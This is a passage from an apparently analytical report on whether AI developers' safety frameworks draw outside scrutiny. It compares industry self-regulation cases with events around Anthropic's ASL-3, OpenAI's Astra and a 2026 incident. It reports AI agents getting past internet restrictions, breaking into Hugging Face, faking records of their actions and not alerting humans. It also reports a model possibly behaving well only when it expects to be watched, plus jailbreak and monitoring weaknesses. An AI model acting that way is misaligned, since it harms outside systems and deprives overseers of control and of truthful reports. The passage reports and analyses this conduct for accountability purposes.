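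Some scholars expected such a code to improve its members through embarrassment, shared values and practical advice. Others expected it to attract companies that wanted a better reputation without the expense of earning one. These companies could use the code as a "smoke screen", because outsiders would find it harder to tell them from careful companies.

King and Lenox could test this because the TRI covered members and non-members alike. They used data from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. The number of member companies rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and since these were mostly large, they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. Companies had to act on an accidental spill of one pound of arsenic, but the limit for isopropyl alcohol was 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counted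 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given sector would normally emit that year, and took the difference:

$$RE_i = E_i - (\alpha + \beta_1 s_i + \beta_2 s_i^2)$$

$E_i$ is the facility's weighted emissions, and $s_i$ is its size, measured by number of employees. They estimated the coefficients separately for each sector and year. A facility with a positive score pollutes more than expected. They standardised these scores, combined them into one figure for each company, and looked at how it changed from year to year.

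The companies that joined were larger and better known than the others, and polluted more than expected for their size and sector. After 1990 they improved no faster than non-members, and in two of the four main analyses they improved significantly more slowly. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company or facility only with itself over time, but that method can measure the effect of membership only from those that joined or left during the period. The study gives good reason to doubt that membership helped, though its evidence that membership did harm is weaker.

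The chemical industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half overall, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990, but not among members of Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the code might have directed public attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, it did some good, but mostly for people who lived near those companies' factories.

The members might have looked dirtier than other companies because they reported their emissions more carefully. The study also measured routine pollution, whereas Bhopal was an accident and several of the codes dealt with accidents. King and Lenox did not try to measure accident prevention, because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of how well a company manages the risk.

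By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, as its representative pointed out in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to a government report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. They could not have done this research if the companies had chosen which figures to publish. Outside checks under the industry's own code came almost two decades after Bhopal, and the law on emissions data was an important step towards them.

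### Nike's code of conduct

Nike bought its shoes from factories in Asia that it did not own, and for some years it said it was not responsible for conditions there. Labour organisers in Indonesia knew about the conditions by the late 1980s. In 1992, Jeffrey Ballinger, an American critic of the company, published an Indonesian worker's pay slip in *Harper's Magazine* and calculated that she earned about 14 cents an hour. Nike adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers that year.

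The campaign grew over the next few years because Nike was so well known. Nike spent enormous sums associating its name with famous athletes, so activists could embarrass it much more easily than an Indonesian factory owner Americans had never heard of. They targeted Nike even though its competitors used similar factories. University students were useful allies because universities licensed their names and logos to sportswear companies and could threaten to stop.

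Nike's code gave activists a standard to check its factories against. In November 1997, someone leaked an inspection report that Nike had commissioned from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The inspectors had found that workers in parts of a factory in Vietnam were breathing a toxic solvent at many times the legal limit. The New York Times reported the story on its front page. A few months earlier, Nike had publicised a favourable review of its factories by Andrew Young, a former American ambassador to the United Nations. Critics could now compare Nike's own evidence with its code and public statements.

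In May 1998, Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, admitted that people had come to associate the company with "slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse". He promised to raise the minimum age for workers, adopt American air quality standards in the factories, and involve independent organisations in monitoring them. In 2005, Nike published the names and addresses of its suppliers, which allowed outsiders to check conditions for themselves.

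Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike in 1998, arguing that it had misled the public about conditions in the factories that made its products. His lawsuit relied partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta and the nonprofit organisations would use against AI companies in 2026. The state's highest court allowed the case to go ahead in 2002, and Nike settled in 2003 by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitored factories. Before settling, Nike had decided not to publish its next social responsibility report because of the legal risk, so lawsuits over voluntary statements may lead companies to make fewer of them.

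Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, compared wages in the parts of Indonesian industry that activists had targeted with wages elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. Real wages rose a good deal in the targeted businesses without significant job losses, though small plants became more likely to close. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, used Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone had limited results. Public pressure made Nike check its suppliers against its code, but occasional inspections can't change much if a factory's customers keep demanding lower prices and faster deliveries.

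### The Facebook documents

Facebook's critics had argued for years that its products harmed teenagers and spread dangerous material. The company's own researchers had been studying these problems, but outsiders lacked proof of what it knew. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them that September, and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can penalise companies for misleading investors.

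A 2019 slide from Facebook's leaked research on Instagram, which it owns, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In March 2021, before the leak, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that, according to the research he had seen, social apps could be good for mental health. Facebook replied that the slide referred only to girls who already had body image issues, and that for most of the other problems it had asked about, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. The statistical point was fair, but few people were inclined to trust Facebook's interpretation because it had not published the research until the leak forced it to.

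The Journal also used the documents to reveal cross-check, a programme that had shielded some prominent users from normal enforcement of Facebook's content rules and covered at least 5.8 million people in 2020. Facebook had said that these rules applied to everyone. It had also told its Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its decisions, that the programme affected only a small number of decisions. The board publicly complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. It then reviewed the programme and made a long list of recommendations in December 2022, and Facebook accepted most of them at least in part.

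Haugen's evidence had this effect because people could compare it with specific claims and because it was easy to understand. A parent does not need to know how a recommendation algorithm works to be alarmed that a company privately thought it was making girls feel worse. Haugen had also prepared with lawyers and a press strategy, and testified to a Senate committee within a month of the first article.

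New laws took much longer. The Senate passed a bill to protect children online by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Britain passed an online safety law in 2023, but had started drafting it before the leak. Attorneys general from more than 40 US states sued Facebook, by then called Meta, in October of that year. Managers at the company responded to the leak partly by restricting which employees could see discussions of safety research. This made another leak less likely, but it may also have made it harder for staff to learn about problems and fix them.

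### A disaster that changed little

Three Mile Island and Bhopal led to action, but even a terrible event doesn't always do so. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Few events could draw more attention or sympathy. Gun control groups had for years proposed background checks for more gun sales, and about 9 in 10 Americans told pollsters they agreed. The following April, the proposal failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

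Birkland offers two explanations that fit this case. People blamed school shootings on many causes, including guns, violent video games and bad parenting, and the federal government could do little about several of them. After the shootings he studied, Congress settled on harsher penalties for the gunmen and more money for school security. He also suspects that clarity can make compromise harder, because when a proposal would obviously restrict guns, opponents of restrictions know exactly what they have to stop.

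A 2005 federal law also shielded gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Families of nine Sandy Hook victims got around it by suing Remington, which made the rifle, over its advertising under Connecticut's consumer protection law. They obtained $73 million in 2022. Congress passed a modest gun law a few months later, after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas. Sandy Hook may have contributed to that law, which passed nearly ten years after the shooting.

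The accident at Three Mile Island killed no one, but it led to a permanent system of inspections. The size of the harm is therefore a poor guide to how much scrutiny will follow. It matters more who is organised on each side and what powers they have.

### The conditions behind lasting scrutiny

Four conditions seem to have helped in these cases, though not all of them were present each time:

| Case | Identifiable victims | Comparable data | Body with powers | Prepared proposal |
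|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | No deaths, but many people fled | INPO's rankings, which only the industry saw | NRC, which could shut a plant | The Kemeny Commission's, within seven months |
| Bhopal (US response) | Thousands killed | Yearly emissions of each plant | EPA and state regulators | Right-to-know laws |
| Nike | Factory workers | Little before 2005 | No regulator, but universities had contracts | Independent monitoring |
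| Facebook | Teenage girls | None across companies | State attorneys general, foreign regulators | Child safety bills |
| Sandy Hook | 26 people killed | Not the main obstacle | Congress, where the proposal failed | Background checks |

Five cases can't prove that any of these conditions is necessary, especially as people remember the campaigns that succeeded and forget the others. King and Lenox suspect, more narrowly, that an industry's own rules work only if "informed outsiders" can impose penalties. These outsiders could be regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners who publish what they find. Their main difficulty is getting the information. The chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

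Under AI safety frameworks, as under the early version of Responsible Care, companies choose their own goals, judge their own progress, and describe procedures more often than results. But a chemical plant releases chemicals that people can measure every year, even if the company never has a serious accident. The frameworks mostly deal with catastrophes that have not happened, and the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that a company is careful. A company with a 5% chance of causing one each year would have about a 60% chance of avoiding one for ten years.

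Outsiders have to examine a company's precautions instead of waiting for results, which is roughly what the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does for nuclear plants. But its inspectors had an advantage because the utilities already had years of experience with dozens of similar reactors and could largely agree on what a well-run plant looked like. AI developers use different tests and thresholds from one another, and nobody yet knows which of their safeguards would work on a much more capable model.

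King and Lenox note that government regulation also reduced competition between the utilities, so a company that spent more on safety did not have to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival. AI developers compete fiercely and don't insure each other against accidents. If they set up their own version of INPO, competition law might limit how far they could punish a member that broke the rules.

INPO has kept its scores private for decades, which makes California's rules on confidential summaries look less bad. But the chief executives who see INPO's rankings can compare every plant, and the NRC can shut one down. A Californian official who reads a summary of one company's internal risks may have nothing to compare it with and no power like the NRC's.

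Critics of AI companies can't cite victims of a catastrophe. A near miss might be enough to prompt scrutiny, as it was at Three Mile Island, and the break-in at Hugging Face is an obvious candidate. Critics already propose independent audits, which California removed from SB 53 and Illinois has since adopted. If Birkland is right, though, a serious accident would give every group with a complaint about AI a chance to promote its own solution, and opponents of data centres have the support of far more voters than advocates of audits do.

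## Whether jumps in model capability bring scrutiny

Jumps in model capability may bring scrutiny of AI companies' safety frameworks even without an accident. When a model crosses a capability threshold, reporters have a reason to read the developer's framework to see what it requires next, and critics can compare the company's conduct with those requirements. If this is right, the frameworks had few readers before 2025 because no model had yet triggered the more demanding safeguards, and more capable models will bring more readers.

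Three events between May 2025 and September 2026 test the idea that jumps in model capability bring scrutiny of companies' safety frameworks. An event supports the idea only if someone cited the framework's text, asked whether the company had complied, or demanded a change, rather than just reporting that a model was dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting the weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, ASL-3 adds classifiers that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow class of weapons information.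 It also adds more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. The weights are so large that a slow enough connection gives staff time to notice a theft.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the extra protection. It described the step as a precaution that the RSP allowed, and said it might remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold for requiring them. But Anthropic also wrote that the RSP requires the higher standard whenever the company has not established that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Uncertainty can therefore be enough to trigger the rule, so the RSP may have required the step.

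Precautions are not very newsworthy, especially when they cause no delay. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to prepare for ASL-3 while its previous model still didn't need it. Crouse's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (2025), published on the trade site TechRepublic, described the filter and the limits on outgoing data. It introduced the RSP as Anthropic's "internal AI responsibility policy", so a reader could easily have missed that the policy was a public promise.

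*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. A commenter asked whether calling the safeguards "precautionary" meant that Anthropic had not technically broken it. This was direct scrutiny of the RSP's text, but many of the forum's readers already knew what the RSP was. The launch gave this audience something to check, but it does not seem to have made the audience much larger.

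### Claude Mythos Preview and the simulated attack

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test AI models. Because the institute is a government body, the result should have been more credible than a company's own announcement.

However, finishing the test did not cross a threshold in Anthropic's framework. The thresholds that had worried Karnofsky in the earlier RSP concerned weapons and automated AI research. Version 3, which had replaced that RSP two months before, no longer required a delay after a dangerous result. In April, the main step it required next was a report. As Karnofsky describes it, version 3 requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports on all its models, including those it uses only internally, and requires outside review of the reports only at a very high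 level of capability.

Even so, Anthropic was cautious. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, and Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated her remark in August. It also mentions that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February, but does not connect this with Mythos. A look back at Anthropic in an article about OpenAI is weak evidence of how people reacted in April. Still, the hypothesis depends on outsiders having a rule to hold a company to, and a company's decision to be careful does not give them one.

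### GPT-6 Astra and the instruction to halt

OpenAI's framework did require the company to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, less than a month after saying that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, OpenAI found that Astra had them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. In tests on a hardened browser, Astra linked unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

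OpenAI's summary of the finding paraphrases the first of the framework's two definitions of Critical, which requires working exploits in "many" hardened systems, but the examples OpenAI published cover one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a company that tested Astra for OpenAI, observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, according to *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, an outside review. The reviewer still accepted the Critical rating. A strict reader could have argued that OpenAI declared Critical too early, but watchdogs have little reason to complain about that.

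It is harder to tell whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. During August it kept its largest planned training run on hold and many Astra workloads paused, but it acknowledged that some Astra training and evaluation continued under stricter controls. It restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it announced the finding. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the model's release on 3 September, two days after the announcement.

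OpenAI could reply that it no longer had a reason to halt by the time it made the finding, because it had put its new security requirements in place before the restart. This is a fair reading if those requirements amount to a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI's safeguards must stop malicious users and contain the model if it takes unauthorised actions. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But it does not give a minimum acceptable score. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI set a standard or described what it had already built.

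The press mostly assumed that OpenAI was following its framework. In August, Axios wrote that OpenAI would slow down work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* said that OpenAI's steps "follow the framework's rules for a model this capable". Neither the Axios article nor Axios' later report on the planned rewrite of the framework mentions the instruction to halt.

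The only framework Axios quoted directly in that first article was Anthropic's RSP. To show how unusual OpenAI's slowdown was, Axios reproduced the passage in which Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis, because OpenAI's announcement led a widely read outlet to quote a change that a competitor had made to its framework six months earlier.

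By September, news coverage also included the practical effects on customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the Critical rating and warned that the new safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. Customers needed to know this, but it would not have helped them judge whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

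Officials added little in public. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later confirmed that the company had gone through the standard testing process with the government, which asked for no changes. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* doubts that the people running this testing understood what they were dealing with. Even if they did, their approval would not show that OpenAI had followed its own framework.

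The same reviewer looked much more closely at OpenAI's safety evidence. In one test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and left decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the decoys 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI presented this as evidence that Astra was better aligned (more likely to behave as its developers intend). The reviewer suspects that Astra recognised the decoys and expected to be caught. A model that behaves well only when it expects to be watched would also score zero on this test. Few journalists have time to examine evidence this closely, and nothing obliges OpenAI to respond when someone does.

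Astra's capabilities were only part of the reason for the attention, because OpenAI announced its concerns just weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face. The company tied its two-week pause in training to the break-in rather than to the threshold. The pause was its most dramatic action that summer, but it would be weak support for the hypothesis even if everyone had read the framework.

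### Why a higher score is not news

Most jumps in capability first appear as higher scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Companies report such gains with almost every release, so another one is unremarkable. The scores can also mislead people who don't know how the tests work.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and exploited a different published flaw. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about old flaws during training, which would have inflated its score, so it assembled a new test set of 20 recent flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol on these.

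Some of OpenAI's biology tests are even easier to misread. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may be able to answer more of them than it does, so OpenAI counts each refusal as a success to get a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Several of Astra's scores jumped, which OpenAI attributed mostly to the model refusing more often. A reporter who took the higher scores as a sign of greater ability might have announced a more dangerous model, when the main change was better safety training.

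A capability threshold is supposed to solve this problem by requiring a response when a model reaches a set level. But *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, written by someone who follows these tests closely, complains that it was unclear from OpenAI's results on AI self-improvement how far Astra was from that level. Companies weigh the scores and other evidence in private, and outsiders usually learn that a model has crossed a threshold when the company announces it.

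The company can therefore prepare its explanation and choose when to announce that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI gave the August story to Axios first, and Anthropic announced its ASL-3 safeguards with the model they protected. By contrast, officials and the public learn of Birkland's focusing events at the same time. The company's announcement also usually includes its solution, so there seems to be little left to ask about.

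### Karnofsky's grey zone

Karnofsky thinks the original idea behind the frameworks had a deeper flaw. He and METR had imagined a single line that a model would cross as it became dangerous. The model would cross it early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risks on the public, but late enough that a company's warning would have a realistic chance of persuading governments to act.

He now believes that there are two lines, possibly a long way apart. A company may become unable to show that the risk is low long before anyone can show that it is high. He calls the space between them the grey zone. To put it more exactly than he does, suppose that the evidence is compatible with any level of risk between $L$ and $U$, and that people agree a risk above $\tau$ would be unacceptable. The company can show that its model is safe enough if $U<\tau$, and its critics can show that it is too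 dangerous if $L>\tau$. The model is in the grey zone when

$$L \le \tau \le U.$$

A precautionary framework takes effect when $U$ reaches $\tau$. Governments and the public, if Karnofsky is right, react only when $L$ does.

ASL-3 is his main example. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite efforts that included a well-funded randomised controlled trial. The trial's results were still to come when he wrote in February 2026.

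Karnofsky concludes that a company that paused in the grey zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm, and that its competitors might even find it easier to raise money and recruit. He is similarly pessimistic about the exemption in METR's proposal, which would let a company keep going if it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. METR meant the admission to be alarming, but Karnofsky expects that hardly anyone would be concerned, and that other developers would learn they could abandon a commitment once it became inconvenient.

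This argument suits the company he works for, and he led the revision that removed the company's implied commitment to pause. Still, it explains quite well why ASL-3 caused so little alarm. It does not fully explain the lack of scrutiny, because outsiders can ask whether a company applied the safeguards it promised without knowing how high the risk is. But the lack of alarm does contribute to the lack of scrutiny, since people rarely check precautions against a danger they don't believe in.

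### Whether cyberattacks are different

Evidence that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon is especially hard to produce. Nobody can let novices try to make a real weapon with its help, so researchers have to infer the danger from safer tasks. A cyberattack is easier to demonstrate, because an official can understand whether Mythos finished the 32 steps without knowing what counts as a good score.

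Outsiders can also confirm a software flaw. While OpenAI was testing Astra on the 20 recent flaws, the model found two that nobody had known about and used them in an attack. OpenAI was disclosing them to the software's maintainers, who could verify them without trusting OpenAI's benchmarks. The company went from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding in 25 days, whereas Anthropic had not resolved the question about Opus 4 in nine months. Uncertainty about what a model can do may be fairly limited in cybersecurity.

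The safeguards are also hard to assess. It was far easier for OpenAI to show that Astra could attack a hardened browser than to show that no customer would get it to do so. The outside reviewer thought that a determined user could still jailbreak Astra, and that OpenAI was in practice relying on its monitoring to catch the attempt. Anyone judging whether such safeguards are good enough for release has to read the less exciting parts of the framework and system card.

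Cyber capability seems to interest officials. Britain had built its own test, and in August 2026 the Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before their release, though incidents may have prompted this as much as test results did. But the administration was designing a new process instead of checking companies against the promises they had already made. Axios reported that companies had many unanswered questions after a briefing, including who would review the models, how long reviews would take, and how much risk to the nation would be too much.

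## Whether incidents and insiders' warnings bring scrutiny

Catastrophic risk from AI drew much more attention in Washington between July and October 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, a researcher left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down. If greater attention to the risk is enough to bring scrutiny of the safety frameworks, that scrutiny should have appeared in these months.

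### The break-in and the first letters

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, and the test environment should have had no connection to the internet. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, each a model working through a task on its own. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave these figures to a Senate subcommittee in September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

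Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. The delay itself was politically damaging. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help, so officials could accuse OpenAI of losing control of its agents and failing to notice.

In their first letters, officials mostly asked for facts. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Three days later, the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve any evidence that might matter in a lawsuit, including its policies for keeping evaluations safe. In the same letter, they told OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General's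 office, 2026).

That demand fits poorly with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the attorneys general did not mention. Under the framework, OpenAI relies on such tests to judge how dangerous a model is. If it had stopped these tests but kept training, it might not have noticed when a model reached the Critical level. The attorneys general had good reason to want a pause, since the test itself had become dangerous, but a reader of the framework might have asked OpenAI to pause training too.

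Other politicians drew nearly the opposite lesson from the break-in, which could support demands for looser safeguards as well as tighter ones. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate it because a leading American one kept refusing to help. Five Democratic senators mentioned this in a letter criticising the Trump administration's unpredictable reviews of new models. Senator Warner's office announced the letter on 4 August in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In the text from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the senators warn that customers may turn to foreign models if American developers seem to be "overcorrecting".

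### Two questions about the Preparedness Framework

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, and 28 other House members sent OpenAI 23 questions (Representative Casar's office, 2026). In question 11, they asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, "at what capability level, on what date, and by whom", which safeguards that classification required, and whether they were in place before the test began. Nobody could answer question 11 from public documents, and the answer bears directly on whether OpenAI had complied with the framework.

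Question 22 is about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released without certain safeguards against misalignment, arguing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Casar and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI's models now "clearly demonstrate such autonomous capabilities" and asked what it was doing to comply. They did not reopen the argument about whether OpenAI had read its framework correctly, but if they were right about the models, the safeguards were required even on OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI could have replied that hundreds of agents passing notes to each other are not the same as one model working alone for a long time. It would then have had to explain what it meant by long-range autonomy, which it had already admitted it couldn't measure well.

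The question closely follows the complaint The Midas Project made six months earlier. In February, the dispute interested a few specialists and some of the press. The break-in gave 29 members of Congress a reason to take it up, and the specialists' work let them ask a precise question.

More evidence came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an outside investigation. Casar (2026) concluded from these reports that the trouble started well before July. The agents first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the evaluations continued both times. Some agents faked records of what they had done, and none of them alerted a human.

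The outside investigation was narrow. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mainly examined the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. They did not review OpenAI's own investigation or establish when the company learned what its agents were doing. These limits prompted new questions from senators in September, many about the audit itself.

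### The resignation and the letters of September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", as CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

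The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes a broader reaction than earlier warnings from staff at the two companies received. Democrats led the reaction, but some Republicans joined, and several of the lawmakers had rarely spoken forcefully about AI regulation before. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI.

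Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the letter, in which he opened an investigation and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He also asked for internal policies, training materials, source code, activity logs, communications and the agreements governing the outside investigators' work. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless", saying it had continued the tests after it knew its agents had gone rogue. The security alerts in June and July partly support this claim, but they do not prove that anyone senior understood what was happening.

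Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote a letter on the same day citing reports that OpenAI had restricted the outside investigation and that its agents had left nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website (Blumenthal, 2026). He asked why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September when it considered the model harder to monitor. Chris Van Hollen, also a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks, Scripps News reported. Such access could let officials judge whether the safeguards worked without relying on the company's account.

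Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, but all three senators wrote to OpenAI. According to reports, he complained that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety, but did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise in its RSP. A senator who wanted to question Anthropic about its promises would have needed to find the details elsewhere. One obvious subject was Anthropic's commitment to pause, which it had dropped in February.

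Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he called for outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. The essay gave politicians more reason to discuss new arrangements than to examine what the companies had done under the old ones.

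An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so a broken promise in a framework could give it grounds to act, but it has not said publicly whether it is investigating the frameworks.

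### How often officials cited a framework

Five of the letters to OpenAI show how rarely officials used the framework when they questioned the company:

| Date (2026) | Sender | Main request | Preparedness Framework | New laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing | Not named | No demand |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Preserve records, stop similar tests | Not named | No demand |
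| 10 August | Casar and 28 other House members | Release logs, answer 23 questions | Two questions on compliance | "Federal guardrails" |
| 2 September | Casar | Answer the remaining questions | One question repeated | No demand |
| 9 September | Blumenthal | Answer seven questions | Not named | His own bill on independent audits |

Excluding Casar's follow-up, Casar and Blumenthal asked 30 numbered questions between them, two of which concerned the framework. Neither of the two letters that name the framework quotes a sentence from it. Question 22 paraphrases one of its requirements, which shows that someone in Casar's circle knew what the document said.

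A broader count would include requests that touch on the framework without naming it. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. Under the Preparedness Framework, a board committee oversees decisions about safeguards, so an honest answer might show whether this oversight works. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to preserve its safety policies for evaluations. Hawley's request for policies and procedures was wider still, and OpenAI could hardly comply fully without handing over records of how it had applied the framework. But Axios, MeriTalk and CyberScoop all described his letter without mentioning the framework, so most people who followed the investigation in the news would not have learned that the framework existed.

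Outside the letters, the demand was overwhelmingly for new rules. The Straits Times names three Republicans and three Democrats who called for action or new rules in the week of the resignation, besides two senators already writing a bill. It doesn't report that any of them mentioned a company's framework. Even Casar, who had asked the most exact questions about compliance, agreed that week to sponsor the House version of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development.

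Lawmakers had some good reasons to prefer this. They get little credit for enforcing a document that a company wrote for itself and can rewrite, quoting it might suggest that they accept it as the standard, and those who think it is too weak will want to replace it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, made a related criticism of state laws in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), saying that most of them ask companies to "come up with their own safety plan" and follow it.

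New rules can also direct attention back to the frameworks. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports a House bill under which licensed outside organisations would judge whether each company's framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. But a bill can take years to pass, and in the meantime somebody could ask whether OpenAI had followed its existing rules.

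### What OpenAI answered

Casar and his colleagues had asked for answers by 24 August. OpenAI replied a week late and referred them to a conference presentation, its blog post on the incident, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports by the companies Hugging Face and JFrog. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but it did not describe them or say how many there were.

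Casar called the reply insufficient and listed nine open questions. One was how OpenAI had classified its models under the Preparedness Framework and whether the required safeguards had been in place. His list omitted the sharper question about GPT-5.3-Codex, but he still expected full answers to everything by 15 September. He belonged to the House minority, which can't issue subpoenas, so OpenAI could leave the question unanswered without breaking any law.

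When reporters asked about Hawley's and Van Hollen's letters, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report. OpenAI had disclosed a good deal, including facts that its critics used against it. But a report on how agents escaped does not show which safeguards the company had promised to apply to them. In November, California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI had shown the same preference for already published material in its response to his subpoena.

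On the day Hawley and Blumenthal sent their letters, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules covering testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). There is no reason to assume that OpenAI was insincere, but the proposal also suited the company, because a debate about which rules Congress should write is more comfortable for it than one about whether it followed its own safety rules.

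### From the hearing to December

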